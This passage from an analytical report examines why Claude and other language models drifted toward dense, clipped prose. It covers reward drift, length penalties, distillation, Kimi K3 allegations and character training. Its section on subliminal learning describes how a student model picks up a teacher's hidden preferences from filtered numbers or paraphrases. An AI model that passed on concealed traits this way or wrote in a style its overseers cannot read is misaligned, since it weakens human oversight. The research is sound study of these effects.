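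The effects were weaker in essays. Stacked nouns changed significantly for only two models, and the distances between related words stayed the same or grew slightly after translation. Clark and colleagues suspect that long exchanges encourage compression, because each essay answered a single prompt while a chat had up to twelve replies. The type of text could also explain the difference, since models have learned from many ordinary school essays and an essay assignment contains no program code to refer to. Comparing the first and twelfth replies within the same conversation would help separate these explanations.

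#### Differences between models

Within the Olmo family, the effects were larger in the Instruct model than in the base model, and larger still in the reasoning model, Think. Think, which has only 7 billion weights, used rare combinations as heavily as the most advanced models did. So this part of the style requires neither a large model nor anything specific to Anthropic.

Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons (seven measures in three settings), and in eight of them the models' 95% intervals did not overlap. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports a similar improvement in vocabulary, with a measure of distance from human word use falling from 0.064 to 0.052. Clark and colleagues used only ten chats and five coding sessions per model and did not correct their significance tests for multiple comparisons, so a consistent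 pattern across many measures is more convincing than any single difference.

#### No readers took part

The study counts constructions and relies on older research for the claim that they are hard to read. That research found average effects, often with sentences that psychologists wrote for experiments. Some of the constructions also cause readers little trouble. The program counted "categorize", "pooling" and "mirrors" as nouns used as verbs, but few readers would stumble over those. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that familiar kinds of object relative clauses are easier to read.

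To test how much the style matters, researchers could give half of a group of readers Claude's reports and the other half careful paraphrases with the same content, then record how long they took and how many questions about the content they answered correctly. People should write or check the paraphrases, since translating into Japanese and back introduces mistakes. Testing programmers and non-programmers separately would show whether "verified red" is hard to understand for everybody or only for non-programmers.

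### How rewards for correctness let readability drift

If a reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, a clipped phrase such as "verified red" earns the same reward as its plain translation. On average, training then makes neither style more likely, but in a single training run chance can shift the model a long way toward one of them.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a task and 12 succeed. The average reward is 0.75, so each success is 0.25 above it and each failure 0.75 below. Some attempts use a short wording and some a long one, and the wording has no effect on success. If the short wording happens to occur in eight successes and one failure, its total is

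8 × 0.25 − 1 × 0.75 = +1.25,

and the total for the long wording is

4 × 0.25 − 3 × 0.75 = −1.25.

The algorithm makes the short wording more likely, even though the wording contributed nothing to the result. The next group of attempts will contain more of it, and chance may then favour either wording. A wording that becomes very rare is unlikely to recover, because the algorithm can reward only what the model writes. If the developer penalises moving away from the reference model, the penalty would pull the wording's frequency back towards that model's.

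A second experiment by Clark and colleagues shows this happening. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to turn descriptions of events into sentences. Given a sender, a book and some kids, the model could write "He mailed the kids a book" or "He mailed a book to the kids", and both counted as correct. With no reward for brevity and no penalty for diverging from the reference model, runs that differed only in their random starting points ended up using the shorter wording anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time.

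In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a full-sized model, by rewarding a base model for correct answers without first fine-tuning it on examples. The model became much better at mathematics, but DeepSeek reported that its output was hard to read and mixed languages. For the next version, DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned the model on a small set of readable examples and later added a reward for staying in one language. That reward slightly lowered the model's performance.

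R1-Zero is only partly comparable to Claude. Complaints about R1-Zero concerned the reasoning it wrote before its answers, while complaints about Claude concern the answers themselves. Anthropic also does not start reinforcement learning from a bare base model, as R1-Zero's training did. Still, R1-Zero shows that a model can get better at mathematics while its prose gets worse, and that training on examples of readable writing helps.

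Chance also can't explain why the models' prose changed in the same direction. Random drift could make prose flowery or repetitive as easily as clipped, but Clark and colleagues found many of the same constructions in models from four companies, and Kernion describes a problem that lasted through several versions of Claude.

### A reward for short answers

One possible push is a penalty on length. Developers have a reason to use one, because every token costs computing time and takes up space in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once. In their second experiment, Clark and colleagues set the reward to

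reward = (1 for a correct, well-formed sentence, otherwise 0) − λ × number of tokens,

where λ is the cost of each token. They tried λ = 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, with and without a penalty β for moving away from the original model, and ran each combination three times.

The formula for the balance between reward and penalty, which also describes preference training, predicts the result. For two correct sentences that differ only in length,

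new odds of the shorter one = old odds × exp(λ × tokens saved / β).

With β = 0.04, as in the experiment, saving one token multiplies the odds of the shorter wording by about 1.3 at λ = 0.01, 2.1 at λ = 0.03 and 12 at λ = 0.1. A model that started out using the two wordings equally often would end up using the shorter one 56%, 68% or 92% of the time. At λ = 0.01, the penalty for a token is a hundredth of the reward for a correct sentence, so a developer might not expect it to affect grammar at all.

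The trained models behaved roughly like this. With the penalty β, they chose shorter wordings more often as λ rose. Without β, every run that penalized length at all almost always chose the shorter wording by the end. In the two trained patterns with an optional "that", such as "knew (that) the answer was wrong", these runs dropped "that" more than 98% of the time. People use both forms and are more likely to include "that" when the next words are hard to predict, but the trained models dropped it whether or not a reader might need it.

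The models also began leaving out "that" in patterns the training had not included, such as "was sure that the door was locked". Of four less closely related patterns, only one changed. The models came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house", but only when β was zero. They did not switch from passive to active sentences or shorten "in order to" to "to".

This experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can change grammar without anyone asking for a different style. It is weaker evidence about Claude, because the model was far smaller, it wrote single sentences, and all the wordings it learned to prefer are normal English. "He mailed the kids a book" is no harder to read than the alternative. The experiment did not produce unexplained labels or goals that "bite".

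It is also not known whether Anthropic penalised length when it trained these models. Opus 4.7 wrote more than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, this made it smarter on hard problems but used more output tokens, and the company changed Claude Code's system prompt to make it less verbose. A length penalty strong enough to make the model drop words from its sentences should also have shortened its answers, unless rewards for solving hard problems lengthened them by more.

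Kernion's explanation predicts the long answers made of dense sentences that users complain about, because a model that writes for a reader with an enormous memory has reason to use fewer words on each point but not to make fewer points. A length penalty on its own should produce short answers.

### Does compression help the model reason?

Claude may also write this way because the style is useful to it. Clark and colleagues speculate that models are converging on a dialect that lets them compress information and solve complex problems but is harder for people to read. Some users similarly suggest that the metaphors help Claude. They argue that if it calls a test suite a witness, it can keep track of what the tests do and don't prove without spelling out the relationship every time.

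A model working on a long task writes notes for itself, and the notes take up space in the context window. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens and the model writes a 500-token note after each of 300 steps. The notes fill 150,000 tokens and leave 50,000 for everything else. Cutting each note to 350 tokens would leave 95,000. A model that compressed its notes would then finish more tasks within the limit, so reinforcement learning could make compressed notes more common even without a penalty on length.

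But much of Claudish saves no words. "Tasks wearing a question's clothes" is longer than "tasks phrased as questions", and "bites hardest" has as many words as "matters most". Compression can explain "verified red", the missing "that" and the stacked nouns, but it explains the metaphors poorly unless they help the model in some way other than saving space. The metaphors may have a different source, such as raters or automatic judges that score striking sentences higher than plain ones.

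The style also appears in final replies to the user, where compression should help least because the model has already finished its reasoning for that step. Clark and colleagues analysed only these replies. In a long conversation, a reply stays in the context window and can serve as a note for later work. That would fit with the weaker effects in essays, where the model had nothing more to do afterwards. If replies don't serve as notes, their dense style must carry over from the model's working notes.

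Users' impressions suggest that a model can reason in fragments and still answer people in ordinary sentences. One user who saw GPT-5.6 Luna's hidden reasoning leak into its answers described long runs of fragments without subjects or articles. Yet many of the users who gave up on Claude because of its prose switched to the GPT-5.6 models and found them easier to read.

Researchers could test the proposal by stopping a model halfway through a long task, rewriting its notes in plain English with the same facts, and letting it continue. They would do this once with plenty of room left in the context window and once with very little. If plain notes reduced the success rate only when room was short, the benefit of compression would come from saving space. If they reduced it in both cases, the compressed wording itself would seem to help. If they made no difference, the style would probably be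 a by-product.

A model might also do worse with plain notes only because it was never trained to write them. To rule that out, the researchers would need to train two copies, one rewarded for plain notes and one with no constraint on style, and compare them on the same tasks. DeepSeek's experience with R1 suggests that making the text more readable might slightly reduce performance. But R1 was mixing languages rather than compressing sentences, so the effect could be different for Claudish.

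### Is training on code and mathematics the cause?

Kernion's statement is the best available evidence about Claude in particular, because someone who works on the model's fine-tuning knows which tasks Anthropic added and when, and can see how the writing changes when the mix does. The statement also reflects badly on several of the company's products, so it is unlikely to be advertising for those. However, it is favorable to Opus 5.5, which had come out the day before.

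Kernion may have seen internal experiments that isolate which part of the training changed the prose, or may be offering an expert's opinion after watching several models go wrong. IT之家's summary mentions no experiment and gives no figures for the increase in training on code, mathematics or explanations for other models. The claim that Anthropic trained the later models differently therefore deserves more confidence than the claim that this difference produced Claudish.

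The sequence of versions is weaker evidence than it seems. Kernion's account rests on one turning point, after Opus 4.6, and one partial recovery, with Opus 5.5, and Anthropic will have changed many things between any two of these models. A change between versions would also fit Hillebrandt's suspicion about the longer document on Claude's character, or the theory that later models picked up the style from text by another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos.

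The published measurements also don't cover the turning point well. Clark and colleagues tested no Claude model older than Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, apart from the one that played the user. Druck reports that a score for mannered prose in Claude's articles has risen by 19% since Opus 4, but Opus 4 came out before Opus 4.6, so the figure doesn't show whether the writing got worse only after Opus 4.6. Anyone with access to Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could run Clark and colleagues' procedure on both. Their whole study cost about $250 in model usage fees.

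The improvement in Opus 5.5 shows that Anthropic could influence the style, but it doesn't show what originally caused it. The improvement is compatible with Kernion's view that training on mathematics and code needs to be balanced by rewards for readable explanations. However, such rewards should make a model's writing clearer whatever had made it unclear.

OpenAI also trains its models heavily on code and mathematics, and Clark and colleagues found that they overuse many of the same constructions as Claude, but users complain about Claude far more. Training on correct answers may therefore explain a general shift towards dense prose, while something else made the shift stronger or more noticeable in Claude. One possible cause, from Kernion's account, is Claude's practice in writing for other models. A weaker effort to reward readable prose could also explain the difference.

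The Olmo models provide the best outside evidence that post-training matters, since they share a base model and the effects grow from the base version to Instruct to Think. They don't show that rewards for correct answers are responsible, because Instruct and Think differed in their supervised fine-tuning examples as well as their reinforcement learning, and a model can learn dense prose by imitating dense examples. One Olmo result also calls for caution because a technical fault left the Think model running with its default system prompt instead of the researchers' prompt.

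Researchers could narrow this down by counting the same constructions in the published copies of Olmo 3 from each training stage. If the constructions became more common only during reinforcement learning on code and mathematics, that would support Clark and colleagues' explanation. If they were already common after supervised fine-tuning, the model would have learned them from the fine-tuning examples, and researchers would next need to find out which people or models wrote those examples.

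## How style passes from one model to another through generated text

In distillation, one model, called the student, trains on text generated by another, called the teacher. If a student learned its dense prose this way, its developer may not have wanted the style, and the student's own reinforcement learning may not have produced it. The student would have picked up the style along with whatever skill the developer wanted it to learn. This may have happened when Olmo 3 Instruct learned tool use from sessions that OpenAI's models had generated.

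### How recognisable a model's text is

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested whether a program could tell which of five assistants had written an answer. They collected 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, using the same prompts. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per assistant and tested it on the rest. It identified the right assistant 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*, the researchers themselves got only 60 to 70% right when choosing between two models.

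To find out what gave the models away, they altered the answers in several ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| Paraphrases by another model | 91.4% |
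| Chinese translations by another model | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries by another model | 58.1% |

The classifier can identify the model behind most answers from word choice alone, since shuffling the words lowers its score by only about eight points. It still does well when the answers are translated into Chinese, which replaces every English word, so it must then be using what the models mention, how much detail they give and how they arrange it. Some of the difference is in the content, so a high score doesn't show that two models differ only in style.

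### What a student picks up from its teacher

Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. They then fine-tuned one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, separately on answers from Llama and from Gemma. A classifier could tell the two resulting models apart 98.9% of the time. The fine-tuning text therefore affected style far more than the base model did.

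The second experiment showed that the two students differed, but not whether each resembled its own teacher. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Who Taught You That?* They fine-tuned copies of the small model GPT-2 on text from five different teachers. They trained a classifier to recognise the teachers by common sequences of four parts of speech (such as article, adjective, noun, preposition), and tested it on the students' text. It picked the right teacher in roughly 50 to 70% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. Students evidently inherit sentence patterns as well as vocabulary. Measuring how similar a student's text was to each teacher's identified the right teacher hardly more often than chance.

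Resemblance also doesn't show which model got its style from the other. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers with one model left out, then had them assign each of that model's answers to one of the remaining models, so every answer got a match whether or not the models were related. The classifiers assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, but they also assigned 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, a later Microsoft model that had been trained on a lot of generated text.

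### Subliminal learning

A student model can also pick up traits that nobody can see in the training text, which researchers call subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2025, as Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) describe in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. They gave a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. Cloud and colleagues then filtered out anything that referred to owls and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls 48 percentage points more often than before.

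The usual explanation depends on the two models having the same starting weights. Suppose the teacher's trait comes from a small change Δ to those weights. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the untrained student's by about JΔ, where J records how much each output moves when each weight moves. One training step towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by roughly ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

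Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²,

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's in general, and a liking for owls may come along. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so nothing guarantees any overlap. The argument fits a fine-tuned teacher best, since a prompt leaves the teacher's weights alone.

Most experiments suggest that a shared starting model matters for transfer, but results differ on whether it is essential. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three animal preferences did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports slight transfer between different models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Llama student named cats in a few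 percent of its answers, compared with 57 to 80% for a Qwen student.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports the most systematic comparison, using small base models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's favourite animal more than any control student did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among those students. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. The effect can therefore occur without a shared start, but it is then usually tiny.

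The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only when they used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, although Tang and colleagues got transfer that way in a small model. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under that prompt but 12.9% with no prompt, close to the 8.9% before training.

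Gisler and colleagues used the training text closest to ordinary prose. They gave GPT-4.1 nano a prompt that described it as loving dolphins, then had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. A second model removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. A copy of GPT-4.1 nano trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a neutral model. The gain was almost as large, 18.1 points, when the original sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, but for those two, wording alone was enough to pass on a preference.

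These experiments tested preferences such as favourite animals, not writing habits. Copying a style doesn't require subliminal learning, because the style is visible in the training text and any base model can learn to imitate it. Subliminal learning could matter when a developer tries to filter a habit out. If a company deleted every answer containing "load-bearing" from one model's output and trained a sibling model on the rest, the sibling might still pick up some of the tendency to use the word. To test this, researchers could have a model with a strong verbal tic generate only numbers, train a copy of the same model on them, and count how often the tic appears in the copy's prose.

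### Does Kimi K3 sound like Claude?

Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In August 2026, cmart wrote that models "even mildly distilled from Claude", including K3, sound like Claude. The comment includes two claims, that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's output and that K3 writes like Claude as a result.

The first claim became a political dispute. Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Michael Kratsios, a Trump administration technology official, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers replied that evidence for this was lacking. The LessWrong essay *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* says that distillation from Claude clearly explains some of K3's abilities, but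 nowhere near all of them.

The most specific allegation came earlier, in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, made through hundreds of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says it traced them through request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The exchanges targeted reasoning, tool use, coding and computer vision. A student model trained on the coding sessions would also learn from the prose in Claude's comments and closing reports, even though prose was not a listed target. But these exchanges are unlikely to be the main source of any Claudish in K3, because Anthropic published the allegation two months before it released Opus 4.7, the model with which the clipped style supposedly began.

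#### K3's name for itself

The LessWrong post *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that K3 also called itself Claude in four of ten runs with no system prompt on July 17. Three days later it did so in none of 40 runs, probably because Moonshot had changed something on its servers.

A model's claim to be a different model is weak evidence of distillation. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that 36 of 102 models identified themselves as a different model at least once. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked in Chinese, said it was ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another, which does not prove that Anthropic trained Claude on DeepSeek's answers.

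*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* shows that training on text in another model's style can lead a model to give that model's name as its own. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Olmo 3 32B on Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 1,000 everyday questions, after removing every answer that mentioned a model or an AI company. The trained model called itself Claude in 52.8% of samples, compared with 2.8% after training on human answers to the same questions. The researchers attribute this to Olmo's earlier training on web text in which writers with this style call themselves Claude.

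They then had another model rewrite Claude's answers in "caveman" English ("Brazil have Rio de Janeiro") and trained three other models on the result. The effect almost vanished in two of them and fell from 66 percentage points to 28 in the third, DeepSeek-V3.1. So Claude's style can lead a model to use Claude's name, though a model can also use the name without having the style. K3 may have learned the name from web pages.

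*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* describes a more specific clue that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found. When Greenblatt supplied the opening words of K3's answer, K3 completed them with dated version names such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which the real Claude models never use for themselves. K3's training data must have included technical material about Claude, but program code and documentation also contain such names, so they don't show that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers.

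#### K3's style

The same post compares the models' wording directly by measuring the share of answers that contain each marker. The answers respond to scenarios that tempt a model to lie.

| Marker | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opening like "I want to be direct with you" | 88% | 0% | 11% |
| "genuinely" | 92% | 37% | 56% |
| Em dash | 0% | 92% | 95% |

K3 is closer to GPT-5.2 than to Claude on all three markers, and telling K3 that it was Claude barely changed its style. When the Chinese model GLM 5.2 was told the same thing, the share of its answers containing "genuinely" rose from 28% to 69%. The share containing em dashes also rose, to 93%, although Claude used none here, so GLM was producing something like a caricature of Claude.

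This is evidence against K3 having adopted Claude's voice wholesale, but it is a weak test of cmart's impression. The authors picked the markers by hand for this one kind of question, and none of them measures short sentences or compressed phrases. The comparison also used Sonnet 4.6, which is not the model Kratsios named. A fairer test would compare K3 with Fable 5 and Opus 5 on coding reports, where users complain about the style most.

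### Did Opus 4.7 take its style from Mythos?

A similar conjecture is that the prose of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 became dense because Anthropic trained them with the help of Claude Mythos, a stronger model. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* dates the announcement of Mythos Preview to April 7, 2026, nine days before the release of Opus 4.7. The conjecture is possible even though the gap is short, because a company can use a model internally long before announcing it.

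Mythos could have influenced the Opus models in two ways. Anthropic could have fine-tuned them on text that Mythos generated, which would have taught them to imitate its phrasing. Or Anthropic could have used Mythos to score the answers that Opus produced during training, and Mythos might have given high scores to explanations that models can follow but people can't.

Research on other models has found that students take on their teachers' vocabulary and sentence patterns, which makes the first route believable. Subliminal learning probably adds little, because the two models probably have different starting weights. A commenter on *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* estimates that Mythos is about twice the size of Opus 4.8, and models of different sizes can't share starting weights.

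The evidence for the second route is more mixed. Peng and colleagues found that one Claude model, acting as a judge, preferred "not X, but Y" even where the contrast had no purpose. But a model doesn't reliably favour writing that resembles its own. Wadhwa and colleagues measured how predictable the students' text was to each teacher, and the summaries by Gemma's own student were much less predictable to Gemma than those by other students.

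None of this evidence concerns Mythos itself. If Kernion is right that training on code, mathematics and explanations for other models caused the dense style, Mythos and Opus 4.7 could both have acquired it from the same tasks, without either learning from the other. The two accounts are also compatible, because Opus might have learned to write with Mythos as its reader. Claude's prose may have tended toward density before these models, too. Sun and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less than the other four assistants, though a preference for lists and brief answers could explain some of the difference.

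### Telling copying from similar training

A shared habit is evidence of copying only to the extent that it would be surprising without copying. In symbols,

new odds of copying = old odds × P(habit | copying) / P(habit | no copying).

Suppose that 90% of models trained on Claude's text would use "genuinely" a lot, but so would 60% of models trained in similar ways without it. Finding the habit in a model would multiply the odds that it was trained on Claude's text by only 1.5. If 1% of the other models had the habit, it would multiply those odds by 90. An arbitrary quirk is therefore much better evidence of copying than a useful habit such as brevity, which several companies could arrive at separately.

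Companies can deliberately plant a quirk that passes from a teacher model to a student trained on its text. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and Robey, 2026) describes a method that puts a faint statistical pattern in the teacher's word choices. As the teacher generates text, the method uses a stand-in for the unknown student to help pick the words that should make the pattern easiest to detect in a student after fine-tuning. A model that was trained similarly, but not on the teacher's text, wouldn't reproduce the pattern. cmart speculates that Anthropic gives Claude recognisable phrases for this purpose, but conspicuous phrases would make a poor fingerprint because people repeat them online, where a model could learn them.

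*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a way to identify a model's likely teacher from a list of candidates, using only the student's weights. Researchers could try this on K3 if they have its weights, but the method would have to distinguish between text that Moonshot took directly from Claude and Claude's text on the web.

Anthropic could determine whether Opus 4.7 got its dense style from Mythos by retraining. It could fine-tune one copy of a model on Mythos's answers and another copy on Opus 4.6's answers to the same requests, keeping everything else the same. If only the first copy became dense, training on Mythos's text would be enough to cause the style. To test whether the style could also pass through Mythos's judgments, Anthropic could train two more copies by reinforcement learning, with Mythos judging one copy's answers and people judging the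 other's. Existing checkpoints might also help. If a phrase first appeared during supervised fine-tuning, that would suggest it came from the training text rather than from a judge, and Anthropic could search that text to see which model had written it.

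## How developers train for a chosen style

Developers also shape style on purpose, using the same stages of training that produce unwanted habits. They can write example answers in the style they want, generate them with a prompt that they later remove, have a model judge answers against written principles, or score answers against a list of criteria called a rubric. These methods differ in how precisely the developer has to describe the style and in what else the model learns with it.

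### Example answers

A company that dislikes opening compliments can delete them from its fine-tuning examples. Imitation gives it fairly good control over how often a phrase appears. Suppose a fraction q of the examples open with a compliment, and the model opens with one with probability p. The average training penalty for that choice is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = q. If 5% of the examples open with a compliment, training pulls the model towards using one in about 5% of similar answers. A reward works differently, because it keeps raising whatever scores higher until some penalty stops it. Examples are therefore the better tool for a phrase that should appear now and then.

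However, the model also imitates the rest of the examples, including any habits of the person or model that wrote them. An editor who removes the compliments may leave those habits in place.

### Training with a prompt and then removing it

A developer can also describe the style in a prompt, let the model write in that style, and then train the model to do so without the prompt. Researchers at Anthropic described this method, called context distillation, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, in 2021. They wrote a long prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. They then trained the model to lower

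KL(model with the prompt, model without the prompt),

averaged over many texts. This is zero when the model gives every continuation the same probability with and without the prompt.

A simpler version is to generate answers with the style prompt, delete the prompt, and fine-tune the model on the questions and answers. If the prompted model used a metaphor in 30% of its answers, the trained model should use one in about 30% of its answers without the prompt. Zhao and colleagues used much the same method to train their small models to mention goblins.

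This method moves a style from the prompt into the model's weights. Someone who later removed the system prompt would find the style still there and might conclude that it had never depended on a prompt. The method also preserves effects that the prompt's author didn't intend, such as bullet points in the answers that came from the prompt's layout.

### Written principles

Anthropic's main method uses principles instead of sample sentences. *Claude's Character* (2024) describes how the company trained traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness into Claude 3. Claude wrote possible user messages to which a trait was relevant. Given the list of traits, it then wrote several answers to each message and ranked them by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic trained a preference model on these rankings. People wrote the traits and checked how each one changed Claude's behaviour, but Claude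 produced all the training text.

This method can make a phrase common without anyone choosing it, because the judge can assess a trait only from the wording of an answer. Suppose one answer begins "That's a genuinely fascinating puzzle" and an equally good one goes straight to the solution. A judge comparing them for curiosity might prefer the first. If it did so regularly, training would make the phrase more frequent, even though the principle mentioned only curiosity.

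Anthropic later wrote a much longer document, which it now calls a constitution. In *32 posts tagged “ai-personality”*, Willison recounts how it became public. In late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a text of about 14,000 tokens describing its values. Ten further attempts gave the same text except for one missing parenthesis. The text was not in the system prompt, so Claude must have learned it in training. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had trained Claude on the document, including in supervised learning. In January 2026 Anthropic published a version of over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times as long as its published system prompt for Opus 4.5.

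Anthropic said at the time that it uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude uses the document to write conversations, to write answers that fit its principles, and to rank possible answers. The constitution therefore influences both the examples Claude imitates and the judgments about which answers are better.

Askell and Carlsmith ask for broad traits such as warmth, and they object to needless caveats and unrequested moralising. They don't prescribe sentence lengths, punctuation or favourite words.

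The dates are slight evidence against Hillebrandt's suspicion that the longer document made Claude's prose worse. Anthropic published the longer document two weeks before releasing Opus 4.6, which many users consider the last Claude model to write well. If Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 on that version, the document's length can't be the whole cause. But the publication date doesn't show which version Anthropic used for each model, and it may have trained Opus 4.6 on the shorter one.

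### An open test of character training

Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's procedure on Claude, but Sharan Maiya and colleagues built a public version for small models in *Open Character Training*, published in 2025. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to take on 11 characters, including humorous, deeply caring and malevolent ones. They described each character in a constitution of about ten first-person statements.

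In the first stage, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, read the constitution and answered requests in character. The small model answered the same requests without the constitution. The researchers then trained the small model with DPO, using the larger model's answers as the chosen responses and the small model's own answers as the rejected ones. In the second stage, the small model wrote reflections on its own character and held conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers fine-tuned it on these texts, which fill in details that the constitution's ten statements leave out.

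To see whether the character had changed, they offered a model two traits, such as "poetic" and "precise", and had it answer a request in the manner of whichever it preferred, without naming its choice. Another model then guessed which trait it had chosen. From many such choices the researchers calculated an Elo rating for each trait. Elo is the system used for ranking chess players, in which

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B) / 400)).

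A lead of 400 points means that A should win about 10 times for each time B does.

The ratings shifted in ways that suited each character. When the researchers told the models to stop playing a role, the trained models stayed in character better than models that had only a system prompt and models whose internal activity the researchers had steered towards the character. The trained models' answers were also more coherent than those of the steered models. Scores on general ability tests hardly changed.

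This is good evidence that a few sentences of description can train a broad manner into a small model's weights. It is weak evidence of control over wording, since a high rating for "humorous" doesn't measure which jokes the model tells. The first stage could also have passed on habits that nobody described. The chosen answers came from GLM and the rejected ones from the student, so DPO pushed the student towards GLM's vocabulary as well as the character. Because GLM wrote the chosen answers for all 11 characters, a phrase it uses in every role could have spread to every student.

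### Rubrics that name phrases

Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2, an earlier model than Kimi K3, describes a more exact specification in the form of a set of rubrics. For requests with no checkable answer, K2 wrote several answers and then judged them in pairs against the rubrics. Moonshot also kept training the judge on tasks with checkable results, to keep its judgments tied to an objective standard.

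The core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, fluent and engaging conversation, and objectivity. Under clarity, Moonshot asks for succinct answers in brief paragraphs or compact lists, and for one definite answer when the user wants a choice. Under objectivity, it discourages flattery and remarks about the user's question. Two stricter rules bar an answer from opening with praise for the user or the question, such as "Good question!", and from explaining why it is a good answer.

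The rule about praise needs almost no interpretation, whereas two judges could easily disagree about which of two answers is warmer. A precise rule also makes it easier to establish that a style was intended. If K2 seldom opens with a compliment, Moonshot's report shows that the company wanted this.

Precise rules can still have unplanned effects. Moonshot warns that its rubrics for K2 may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous, because they discourage hedging and reward a single clear recommendation. The overconfidence could come from combining two rules that are each reasonable on their own. A strict rule may also be too narrow. For example, a rule against opening with a compliment may miss one in the second sentence.

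OpenAI's instructions for the Nerdy personality were at the other extreme, asking for playful language without naming any creature.

### Did Anthropic choose Claude's voice?

Because other companies' models write more normally, cmart calls Claude's voice "at least a semi-deliberate choice". That conclusion follows only if Anthropic knew how to avoid the style without unacceptable tradeoffs and preferred to keep it.

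Different companies' models resemble each other in the traits that a written specification usually covers. *Same Voice, Different Lab* ranks 144 personality traits by how strongly these models express them. The models agreed most on the 20 most common traits, such as structured, systematic and precise. The standard deviation of the ratings averaged 9.2 for those traits and 22.5 for traits ranked 51 to 100, which include reflective, decisive and verbose. The models also largely agreed on the traits they avoid, such as foolish and sycophantic.

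So two companies could ask for nearly the same broad character and still get different voices, because the examples and rewards determine the details. The same research shows that one company's voice can also change a good deal between versions. The trait rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 were similar overall, with a correlation of 0.83, but "poetic" fell from 29th place to 124th. OpenAI may have intended that change, or it may have been a side effect of another one, and the rankings don't show which.

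cmart also considers whether raters created Claude's voice through millions of small preferences, and doubts it. Readers have rewarded writers for compelling prose for centuries, the argument goes, and the written record did not come to sound like Claude. But readers of books live with a writer's habits for hundreds of pages, while raters see only one pair of short answers at a time.

Anthropic's own prose is evidence that the company didn't deliberately choose Claude's style. cmart lists Anthropic's constitution for Claude among examples of writing that doesn't sound like Claude. Claude had learned an earlier version of the constitution almost word for word, so its training included a long sample of the prose Anthropic preferred, but it still developed a different voice.

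That doesn't settle the matter, because training a model to know a document is different from training it to answer users in the document's style. cmart also suggests that Anthropic's leaders may like to write in their own voices, or that the company uses an internal model with a different voice.

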